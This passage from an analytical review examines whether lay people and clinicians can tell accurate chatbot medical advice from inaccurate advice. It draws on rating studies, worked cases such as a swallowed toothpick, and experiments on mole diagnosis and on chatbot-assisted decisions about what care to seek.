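| Doctors' | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
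| AI, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

For someone using a chatbot at home, the most relevant comparison is between inaccurate AI answers labelled as AI and doctors' answers labelled as coming from a doctor. Participants rated their trust at 3.93 for the AI answers and 4.15 for the doctors' answers, and their willingness to follow the advice at 3.69 and 3.85. But they judged 88% of these AI answers valid, compared with 86% of the doctors' answers.

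When each answer was labeled with its true source, people trusted inaccurate AI answers slightly less than doctors' answers and found them just as valid. The paper does not test these differences, and each average comes from only about a hundred ratings.

Shekar and colleagues found that the doctor label raised trust in accurate AI answers by a significant 0.45 points compared with the AI label, but raised trust in inaccurate ones by only 0.16 points, which was not significant. They conclude that a desirable source and an accurate answer are both needed to raise trust. If so, people who believed a doctor had written the answers would be better at telling good answers from bad ones. But the study analysed accurate and inaccurate answers separately. Finding a significant effect for one and not the other does not show that the two effects differ, because a non-significant result does not show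 that there is no effect. The larger study by Ruben and colleagues found no significant difference in a label's effect between better and worse replies.

The general direction matches the other label experiments. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), for example, AI text scored 4.07 for trust under a human label and 3.87 under an AI label. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, the label did not significantly change how willing people were to follow any kind of answer.

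Shekar and colleagues also point out that none of the participants had asked the questions or had anything at stake, and that they may have been more at ease with technology than the general public. In the second experiment, 83 of the 96 were under 50. Real patients know their own history and might notice that an answer does not fit them, but they may also be frightened and want to believe good news. Experiments that score people's decisions are needed to show what they do with chatbot advice.

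### Newer chatbots, and errors that stand out

GPT-3 was already old when the study came out. Shekar and colleagues reply that newer models still make things up, and that it is worrying enough that people find an older model's inaccurate answers convincing. Their second point is fair, but the claim about newer models needs evidence from those models, and so far there is a little.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from AskDocs. Five physicians rated the 90 answers for accuracy and ten lay people rated them for trustworthiness, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The physicians' average ratings differed clearly, at 4.03 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay trust ratings were much closer, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83 respectively.

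Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. The correlation was 0.03 for GPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini, but with 30 answers per model, chance could explain the differences. The ratings were also noisy. Each panel's average scores had a reliability of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that another panel of the same size would give identical scores. That much noise would limit the correlation to about 0.5 even if the underlying judgments of lay people and physicians agreed perfectly. Gemini's correlation is close to that limit, and the other two are far below it.

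For GPT-5, lay trust correlated much more strongly with physicians' ratings of logical consistency (0.50) than with their ratings of accuracy. For Gemini and Claude, the correlations with logical consistency (0.45 and 0.11) were about the same as those with accuracy. A reader without medical knowledge can at least notice whether an answer is consistent. GPT-5's more accurate answers also tended to be harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.37). These findings are suggestive at best because they come from only ten lay raters, mostly women, with an average age of about 25.

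In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), lay people distinguished accurate from inaccurate chatbot answers quite well. The 115 participants, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, saw 15 short answers, ten accurate and five inaccurate, about five complaints such as chest pain and a child's fever. On average, they judged 75% of the accurate answers to be accurate (62% to 87%, depending on the answer) and 23% of the inaccurate ones (11% to 36%). They also trusted the inaccurate answers less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. If people judged GPT-3's answers this well, their approval would raise the chance that an answer is accurate from 56% to 81%, rather than to 58%.

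The errors in this study were easier to spot. Denecke and Gabarron had asked an AI service to write deliberately inaccurate answers. In one, a person with recurring heartburn was advised to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, and only 11% thought this was accurate. A subtler answer attributed a headache with disturbed vision to probable eye strain or dehydration, and 36% accepted it. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician, so their reference standard is weaker than the physicians' judgments in the GPT-3 study.

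The order of the answers, which was the same for everyone, may also have helped participants. Each complaint had three answers, and the inaccurate one was numbered second. People who read them in that order had just seen an accurate answer about the same complaint and could compare the two. In the GPT-3 study, nobody saw both an accurate and an inaccurate AI answer to the same question.

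## What could the raters actually check?

In most of these studies, raters could judge only some parts of an answer, because they had only the patient's question, one or two replies and any medical knowledge of their own.

### Seven things a good answer needs

The table compares three kinds of rater: a lay person, a clinician who sees only the question and the unlabelled replies, and a clinician who also has the patient's record and medical references.

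| What a good answer needs | Lay rater | Blinded clinician rater | Clinician with the record and references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wording | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Kind tone | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Relevance to the question | Yes, for the question as asked | Yes | Yes |
| Correct facts | Rarely | Often, from memory | Usually |
| No dangerous omission | Rarely | Often | Usually |
| Fit to this patient | Rarely, except in their own case | Only from what the patient wrote | Usually |
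| Good outcome | No | No | Sometimes, after follow-up |

Readers are the best judges of whether an answer was clear to them and felt kind. Clinicians read medical prose easily, so they have to guess how a patient will take it. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, asked 16 primary care physicians to rate draft replies to patients. The physicians rated AI drafts higher than health professionals' drafts for communication style and empathy, even though the AI drafts were longer, used more complex language and were harder to read. Lay raters can also misjudge clarity, because someone who misunderstands a word may never realize it.

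A reader can tell whether a reply addresses the question, but not always whether it was the right question to ask. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 AskDocs exchanges in which the doctor corrected a mistaken assumption instead of answering as asked. In one example, modelled on real posts, a 67-year-old woman on insulin has stubbed her toe and asks how best to take out a splinter. She needs to go to an emergency department because the toe is red and she has diabetes. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it.

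On 100 such questions, GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption 88% of the time, but 73% of its replies still went along with the mistaken premise. Someone who just wanted the splinter out would probably find GPT-5's reply more relevant than a doctor's instruction to go to hospital.

Lay raters find it much harder to check facts, and their approval was almost no guide to whether GPT-3's answers were accurate. Clinicians can check many facts from memory, but not all. Shekar and colleagues had their physicians rate the difficulty of each question, defining a difficult question as one that general physicians could not answer without other resources or a consultation. Some questions can't be settled even with references. When a HealthTap patient asked whether medical marijuana interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker, both the doctor and GPT-3 replied that there was little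 or no research.

An omission is harder to spot than an error, because the rater has to know what a good answer would have included. Shekar and colleagues had physicians score completeness separately, since an answer can name a correct treatment but leave out others. However, they used only the accuracy scores to group answers into high and low accuracy, so an answer with a serious gap could still have counted as highly accurate.

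Raters in the Reddit study had only the patient's message, which averaged 180 words, to judge whether an answer fit the patient. People reading an answer to their own question know far more, but they may not realise which facts matter. The breast cancer patient whose back pain GPT-4 attributed to muscles and joints might have had no reason to connect the pain to her cancer. A doctor with her record open is much more likely to do so.

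Raters cannot see how the patient fared when they score an answer. A clinician who follows up may find out later, but many complaints clear up whatever the advice was.

### The swallowed toothpick

One person in the Reddit study had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply. They gave it average scores of 4.67 for quality and 4.33 for empathy, compared with 3.33 and 2.00 for the doctor's. Davenport thought the doctor's answer was more accurate, and the surgical literature supports him on the most important point.

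Much of that literature is case reports. *Toothpick ingestion complicated by cecal perforation* (Lovece, Asti and colleagues, 2014) summarises 136 cases. Symptoms began after seven days on average, the toothpick perforated the gut in 79% of patients, and 9.6% died. *Orally ingested toothpick perforating the lower rectum* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 more recent cases and reports only one death.

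These figures exaggerate the danger, because doctors rarely publish reports of toothpicks that passed harmlessly. *Laparoscopic Management of Jejunal Perforation Caused by Toothpick Ingestion* reports perforation in under 1% of cases of swallowed foreign objects, though toothpicks cause a disproportionate share of perforations. Estimates of the complication rate for sharp objects in the stomach reach 35%, so the risk from a toothpick is uncertain.

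The main claims in the two replies compare with this evidence as follows.

| Claim | Written by | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm is highly unlikely | ChatGPT | Probably right for a short, blunt piece, but too confident for toothpicks in general |
| Wood is not toxic | ChatGPT | Right, but the danger is a puncture, not poisoning |
| A dull, cooked toothpick 2 cm long is unlikely to cause injury | ChatGPT | Plausible, although Zhang and colleagues mention a 2 cm toothpick that went through a stomach wall |
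| Without symptoms, it is safe to assume the toothpick has passed | ChatGPT | Wrong |
| After two to six hours it has probably reached the intestines and is hard to retrieve | Doctor | Plausible, although doctors removed 27 of Zhang and colleagues' 68 cases with an endoscope or similar instrument |
| Many people swallow toothpicks without trouble | Doctor | Right |
| If a stomach ache develops, go to the emergency room and mention the toothpick | Doctor | Right, and the most useful advice in either reply |

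ChatGPT's claim about symptoms is wrong because a swallowed object usually takes four to six days to pass, and occasionally as long as four weeks. The doctor's mention of two to six hours suggests that the person had swallowed the toothpick recently. Suppose it was a day earlier, and that one swallowed toothpick in 100 does serious harm. If the delay before symptoms follows an exponential curve with an average of seven days, about 13% of the harmful toothpicks would have caused symptoms within the first day. For someone who still feels well, the risk is then

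(0.01 × 0.87) ÷ (0.01 × 0.87 + 0.99) ≈ 0.87%

A day without symptoms therefore lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.87%. ChatGPT's general reassurance may still be reasonable, but feeling well is a poor reason for it. *Accidental finding of a toothpick in the porta hepatis during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* cites a review in which, among patients who remembered swallowing a toothpick, symptoms began from less than a day to 15 years later.

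Someone who trusted ChatGPT's answer would stop thinking about the toothpick and might not mention it if pain began a week later. That could matter a great deal, because scans often miss toothpicks. CT scans found 43% of them in the older set of cases and 62.5% in the newer one. Lovece and colleagues treated a 64-year-old man with abdominal pain and fever. A CT scan did not show the cause, and surgeons removed part of his colon because they suspected cancer. The laboratory then found a 6 cm toothpick in it. He had eaten meat rolls three days before coming to hospital.

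Lovece and colleagues suggest that endoscopy and ultrasound may be worthwhile for people who know they have swallowed a toothpick and seek advice within 24 to 48 hours, even if they feel well. Neither the doctor's reply nor the chatbot's mentioned this, though a doctor might reasonably decide to wait if the piece was short and blunt.

A lay rater could have noticed that ChatGPT answered the question about dying, acknowledged the person's fear and named the possible injuries. Nothing in the wording reveals the mistake. At most, a very careful reader might have wondered how long a toothpick takes to pass, which neither reply explained.

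The clinicians who rated the exchange for Ayers and colleagues were better placed to check the reply, though none of them worked in surgery or gastroenterology. They may have missed the sentence, or noticed it and still preferred the reply as a whole. A clinician with references could have looked up the usual passage time within minutes. The patient's own doctor could also have asked when it happened and whether the piece had a sharp end.

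### Lung surgery for air under the skin

The second exchange, from HealthTap, is about lung reduction surgery for subcutaneous emphysema. The doctor said no, and GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help.

On its own, "emphysema" usually means a disease that destroys the air sacs of the lungs, but the patient was asking about air trapped under the skin, which is also called emphysema. Surgeons treat some severe cases of the lung disease by removing the most damaged tissue, so GPT-3's answer would have been reasonable if the patient had asked about that disease.

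Lung volume reduction surgery is more likely to cause air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) than to cure it. *Twenty four-month follow-up after bullectomy, unilateral and bilateral lung volume reduction surgery* reports that 10 of 39 patients developed subcutaneous emphysema after lung volume reduction surgery. *Management of post lobectomy subcutaneous emphysema* attributes almost all cases after chest operations to air leaking from the lung. Surgeons sometimes do a different operation to seal a leak that won't close.

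The doctor's "no" was therefore right, and the explanation about a collapsed lung and a drainage tube was broadly right but a little narrow. According to *Subcutaneous and mediastinal emphysema after lobectomy*, doctors usually manage the condition after surgery without another procedure and put in a chest drain if the lung collapses. Most cases resolve, but a few end in respiratory failure and death, which neither reply mentioned.

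Words like "possible" and "not guaranteed" sound careful to a lay rater, and many honest medical answers include them. A rater could have noticed that GPT-3 gave no reason for its answer, while the doctor named a cause and a treatment that anyone could look up. A rater who saw both replies would have known that they disagreed, but not which was right.

A general physician would probably have spotted this mistake without the patient's record. But a physician in a hurry might have marked the answer "Maybe" instead of "No" because of its hedged wording. The record would have helped in deciding what to do next, for example by showing whether the patient had recently had chest surgery.

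### Do clinicians catch errors in AI drafts?

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) tested how doctors in Boston edit AI drafts. This is a different team from the one that compared chatbots on cancer questions from AskDocs. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question about symptoms, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies to 26 messages each. They then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send, without being told where the drafts came from.

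In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), an oncologist judged that the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Two oncologists assessed 56 of the drafts, so the 11 assessments could refer to as few as six drafts. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong or unclear about how urgent the problem was. Incorrect medical facts were less often the cause of the danger.

The 7.1% includes only the dangers that an oncologist noticed, so it can't show how many they missed. Some of the warnings may also have been overcautious, because the oncologists differed widely in the content of their own replies. Their agreement scored 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

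The oncologists did not change GPT-4's drafts much. The drafts averaged 169 words and the edited versions 160, while the replies the oncologists wrote themselves averaged 34. The edited versions were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. The drafts were less likely than those replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or not, or to explain what the doctor would do next.

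Agreement between the oncologists rose to 0.52 when they worked from drafts. Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. The concern is reasonable, but two people who edit the same text will agree more even if both read it critically. The study had no reference standard for the right advice, so we don't know whether the edited replies were better or worse than the handwritten ones.

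The test also differed from ordinary work in ways that could affect how carefully doctors check replies. Nobody's health depended on the replies, which might make doctors careless. But the oncologists did not know they were editing AI text, and doctors who know that a draft comes from a chatbot, like the physicians in the HealthTap study, may be more suspicious. In ordinary work, doctors would also have the patient's record, which the oncologists lacked because the patients were invented.

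In real clinics, doctors do find a lot to change in AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts and reports that clinicians in pilots seldom used them and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. A Dartmouth team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations from a portal with AI drafts. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that errors and unnecessary details gave physicians more editing to do.

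The number of edits is an imperfect measure of errors caught. A doctor may cut a sentence because it is too long, and a count of edits leaves out the errors a doctor misses. Cohn suggests giving doctors drafts with deliberate errors, which would measure the misses directly because the researchers would know in advance what each doctor should find.

### What readers are entitled to judge

Lay ratings still have some value. Patients can't follow advice they don't understand, even if it is correct, and they may not write again to a doctor who seemed annoyed. Ayers and colleagues suggest that responsive messages might help patients take their medicines and keep their appointments, though their study did not test this.

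In the toothpick exchange, ChatGPT deserved part of its higher score. The person asked about dying, and the doctor never addressed that directly. The person was also frightened, and ChatGPT responded to the fear. Anyone can check both points by reading the question and the replies.

In another HealthTap exchange, a lay reader might reasonably prefer the AI's answer because it addressed the patient's question. A 17-year-old with constant headaches, four years after a brain injury, suspected occipital neuralgia (pain from irritated nerves at the back of the head) and asked how to get a diagnosis. The doctor gave her useful advice to see a primary care doctor or a paediatric neurologist soon. GPT-3 explained that no single test is enough for a diagnosis and that doctors combine the patient's history, a physical examination and tests such as scans.

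Readers may also be better judges of clarity than the usual readability formulas. Shekar and colleagues scored the answers in their study with the Flesch formula, which estimates difficulty from the length of words and sentences. The doctors' answers and GPT-3's both scored as difficult, with no significant difference between them, but participants had found GPT-3's easier to follow. The formula ignores spelling and the order of ideas, both of which matter to a reader.

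Clinicians and researchers can also judge communication, and they don't always favor the AI's answers. Lee (2025) found that AI replies to primary care messages often met communication standards but also often fell short.

Completeness is harder to assign to one kind of rater. Readers can check whether a reply covers everything they asked, but it takes medical knowledge to see what they should have asked. GPT-4's drafts for the Boston oncologists contained more explanation, more advice on self-care and more plans for what to do if things got worse than the replies the oncologists wrote themselves. Patients would have noticed these additions and probably valued them, but they would have been much less likely to notice when a draft left out that they needed to come in that day.

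## Do people decide better or worse with a chatbot's answer?

Whether a chatbot's answer improves people's decisions depends on whether the answer is right and how they receive it. Ratings show what people think of an answer, but decisions can be scored against a reference standard, as they were in two large experiments published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. In one, lay people judged photographs of moles more accurately with AI help overall, but did much worse when the AI was wrong. In the other, people who consulted a chatbot about an invented illness chose the right next step no more often than people who used their usual sources, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

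### Harmless mole or melanoma?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 lay people 12 photographs each and asked whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

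The lay participants first had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and answered two practice questions. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin.

The diagnosis came from an image classifier that the researchers had trained, not from a chatbot. They chose the photographs so that every participant saw ten that the classifier diagnosed correctly and two that it got wrong, which was close to its real accuracy. They randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups also saw either a heat map of the areas that mattered most, three similar pictures, or a short written explanation.

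GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations. Its prompt included the classifier's verdict and an instruction to explain the reasons for it to a lay person, so when the classifier was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. In one case the classifier called a harmless but unusual-looking mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay reader had little reason to object. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

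Without help, participants judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly. With help, they judged 75.8% correctly.

### What the 13% and the 21% measure

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu reports that when the AI gave written explanations, people's accuracy improved by about 13% on photographs the AI got right and declined by about 21% on those it got wrong. These figures are percentage-point differences between the share of photographs people judged correctly with the AI's help and the share they judged correctly without it.

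| Kind of help | AI right (10 photographs) | AI wrong (2 photographs) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, apart from rounding and statistical adjustment. For written explanations, (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 is 7.65. People gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

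Wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it, but this does not mean that wrong advice is more persuasive. People who already judge about 70% of photographs correctly can gain at most 30 percentage points from right advice but can lose up to 70 from wrong advice. With written explanations, they gained 13.4 of the possible 30 points (44%) and lost 21.1 of the possible 70 (30%), so by this measure right advice swayed them somewhat more than wrong advice. The calculation assumes that people started out equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong. If they were right on only half of the photographs that fooled the AI, the second figure would rise to 42%, and there would be almost no sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

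The table also allows a rough estimate of how good an AI has to be before it helps. Suppose that people reacted to each right or wrong verdict as they did here, however accurate the AI was overall. If the AI was right in a share *p* of cases, written explanations would break even when

13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 21.1 ÷ 34.5 ≈ 61%

An AI that gave only a bare verdict would make lay people worse at this task if it was right less than 63% of the time. Written explanations gave a larger average gain than the bare verdict as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. These thresholds are approximate because people might trust a poor AI less once they noticed its mistakes.

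There is moderate evidence that a written explanation is worse than a bare verdict when the AI is wrong. Compared with the bare verdict, the written explanation widened the difference between the results for right and wrong advice by a statistically significant 11.3 points (p = 0.032), but neither its larger gain from right advice (p = 0.18) nor its larger loss from wrong advice (p = 0.11) was significant on its own. The gains seem to come from the half of participants who judged each photograph before they saw the AI's verdict, since the same gain of 6.1 points appears in that half alone. The samples are small. If the groups were of equal size, about 78 people in that half read written explanations, and they made about 156 judgments on photographs that the AI got wrong.

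It is much clearer that people followed wrong verdicts at all. Accuracy fell by at least 14 points with every kind of help.

Still, people in this experiment would have scored higher by copying the AI's every verdict (83.3%) than they did by combining its judgment with their own (75.8%). In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the MIT team, similarly says that non-experts improved because they relied on the models, and that the researchers had been able to train very good ones.

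Average accuracy also counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm about a harmless mole, although the missed melanoma is more dangerous. The AI's help raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points but accuracy on melanomas by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The lay participants mostly got better at recognizing harmless moles, which could spare people needless appointments.

### Why the doctors held steady

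The doctors saw photographs of 34 skin conditions, mostly eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash) and a rare lymphoma of the skin. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help and 33% of the time with the AI's help. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. They argue that doctors check the explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on the voices of AI tools for self-diagnosis, similarly argues that lay users have few independent ways to check a recommendation, so the system sways them more easily.

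That is plausible, but the doctors had little room to do worse on this task. Wrong advice lowers a score only when it leads someone to abandon a right answer. The doctors started at 11.5% correct, so they had few right answers to abandon, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%.

The doctors also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right on about 80% of their photographs, so doctors who had copied its answers would have scored far above 33%. Their steadiness when it was wrong may therefore come partly from a general reluctance to follow it, which would also keep them from benefiting from a good tool.

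The researchers gave the doctors' photographs to 320 medical students to compare people with different levels of training. More of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning that they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. But a doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both photographs the AI got wrong, and so of being labeled deferential. The measure therefore reflects knowledge of skin disease as well as deference, so it is unsurprising that people who knew more about skin scored better on it.

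The same problem also affects the finding that the most deferential lay people were the least accurate on their own (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Less accurate people are more likely to be wrong on the two photographs that determine who counts as deferential. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray. That may be true, but the classification would produce some of the pattern.

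In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with a language model that cited its sources. They did not know in advance that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate on average, but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

### Does seeing the AI's answer first make people more deferential?

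Half of the participants in each group saw the AI's verdict together with the photograph. They gave an answer, then reviewed it with the verdict hidden. The other half answered on their own first.

The statistics in the 2025 preprint are weaker than the Columbia article suggests when it describes a clear effect, with both lay people and doctors deferring more when they saw the AI's answer first. Among lay people, the share who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI went first, but the difference was not significant for any kind of help (p between 0.067 and 0.170). Among doctors who read written explanations, the share was 19 points higher before statistical adjustment and 12 points higher after it, and the adjusted difference was not significant either (p = 0.15). Among doctors who saw only the AI's verdict, there was no difference.

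The published abstract, as Stanford lists it, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. That description is fair, because almost all the differences were in the same direction but the groups were too small to settle the question.

Final accuracy was practically the same whether people saw the AI's verdict before or after making their own judgment, with differences of 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for doctors. But when the AI's verdict disappeared and lay people looked at the photograph again, their accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, which suggests they had anchored on the verdict.

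The 13- and 21-point figures seem to come from people who had committed to an answer before consulting a chatbot. People at home usually ask a chatbot before they commit to an answer, so the effect on them could be larger.

### Ten illnesses, three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process of consulting a chatbot about an illness: describing it, reading a reply that may list several possibilities, and deciding what to do. A mole classifier, by contrast, analyzes a photograph directly and gives one verdict.

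Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Their combined lists were the reference standard for naming conditions.

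Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose what level of care to seek and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

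The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right disposition, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When tested alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had.

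The control group did better. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to naming one in at most about 48% of cases. Control participants were also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had marked as red flags.

The four groups chose the right disposition about equally often, 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. With 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a benefit of about five percentage points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

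On a project page, Bean and colleagues summarize the study by saying that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". That was true for naming the illness, but people did about equally well with chatbots and the usual sources when deciding where to go for care, which affects the patient more directly.

### Where the right answer got lost

The table shows two separate drops in accuracy. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with a person, a drop of about 26 points. The second drop, of at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the person's final answer. At least half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition did not list one in their final answer.

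To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the first message contained only part of the information the chatbot needed. In seven of these, people added more symptoms later. One participant playing a patient with gallstones did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that point to gallstones. Others asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else.

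Two chatbots first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the person gave more details. Two others focused on a single term in the message, "Saudi Arabia" in one case, that had little to do with the illness. One chatbot gave someone in the UK an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The most alarming example involved two people given the scenario of bleeding around the brain, both using GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first received advice from GPT-4o to lie down in a dark room, and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages. However, only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a strong warning sign, so missing information may have contributed to the bad advice. The first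 person still should not have been told to rest, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

Participants did only slightly better than chance at picking correct conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right 34.0% of the time, so participants' own judgment added less than five percentage points. The improvement is probably real, since the uncertainty ranges do not overlap (32.3% to 35.9% for the chatbots and 36.3% to 41.4% for participants). The improvement was also small when lay readers judged GPT-3's answers.

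The way chatbots present their advice may make the choice harder. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, describes a reply to a dizzy patient that contained relevant medical information but put the one thing the patient needed to do, answer a question, at the very end. People also used cues that have little to do with accuracy. One participant justified their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

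Some conversations went well. One person playing a patient with a kidney stone corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion. Another held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested, a sensible check that needs no medical training.

People who used the chatbots did no better than the control group, but this did not make them think less of the chatbots. The GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, while the other two groups did not differ from the control group.

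Lay people relied too much on the AI's wrong verdicts about moles in one experiment and made too little use of the chatbots' right suggestions about illnesses in the other. A likely reason is that the mole classifier gave one clear verdict on a question with two possible answers, which was easy to follow. The chatbots gave several possible answers, and people lacked the knowledge to choose among them. In both experiments, lay people's own judgment did little to help them tell right advice from wrong.

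### Invented patients and older models

The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were not ill. They relayed symptoms they had read about, so they may have left out details that a person in pain would mention first. They earned £2.25 for taking part and faced no consequences for choosing wrongly. Real patients would probably try harder, but they would not have a written summary of their symptoms and medical history to copy from. The researchers added irrelevant details to each scenario to imitate real life, but participants could still be sure that everything important was on the page.

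The control group role-played too, so the role-play is a weaker objection to the comparison between groups than to the absolute scores. It could still have favoured the control group if people found it easier to look up a written symptom on a website than to have a conversation about an illness they did not have.

Xu and colleagues' task was artificial in other ways. Participants had a photograph but did not know the patient's age or whether the mole had changed. They had to choose between melanoma and nevus, whereas people at home have to decide whether to show the mole to a doctor, and can go if they are unsure. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound confident. A chatbot that makes its own diagnosis could express uncertainty.

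Both experiments used models from 2024, which are far behind those people use now. Newer models could give better advice, which matters most for disposition. The three models that Bean and colleagues tested chose the right disposition only 56.3% of the time even when they had the full scenario, so perfect communication would have raised people's scores from 43% to only about 56%. Newer models could also get more information from people by asking better questions.

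Models available in July 2026 still often seem to give advice before the patient has answered any questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and reveal the danger only later. They sent these to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In nine of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included self-care advice.

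The vomiting patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. In a case of calf pain after a long journey, all three suggested treatment for a strained muscle before asking about the risk of a blood clot. But when the opening message was "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions. The models' replies seem to be more cautious when a complaint sounds alarming than when a dangerous problem sounds minor.

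Most first replies contained at least three useful questions, usually alongside the advice. The model also corrected a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, eight of the nine times a patient mentioned one. A patient who read to the end and answered the questions would probably have been safer than one who stopped after the advice on bland food. Hua and colleagues used scripted patients, so the study did not measure how many people would do either. It also used only four cases, written to be misleading, so it is better evidence that the problem persists than of how common it is.

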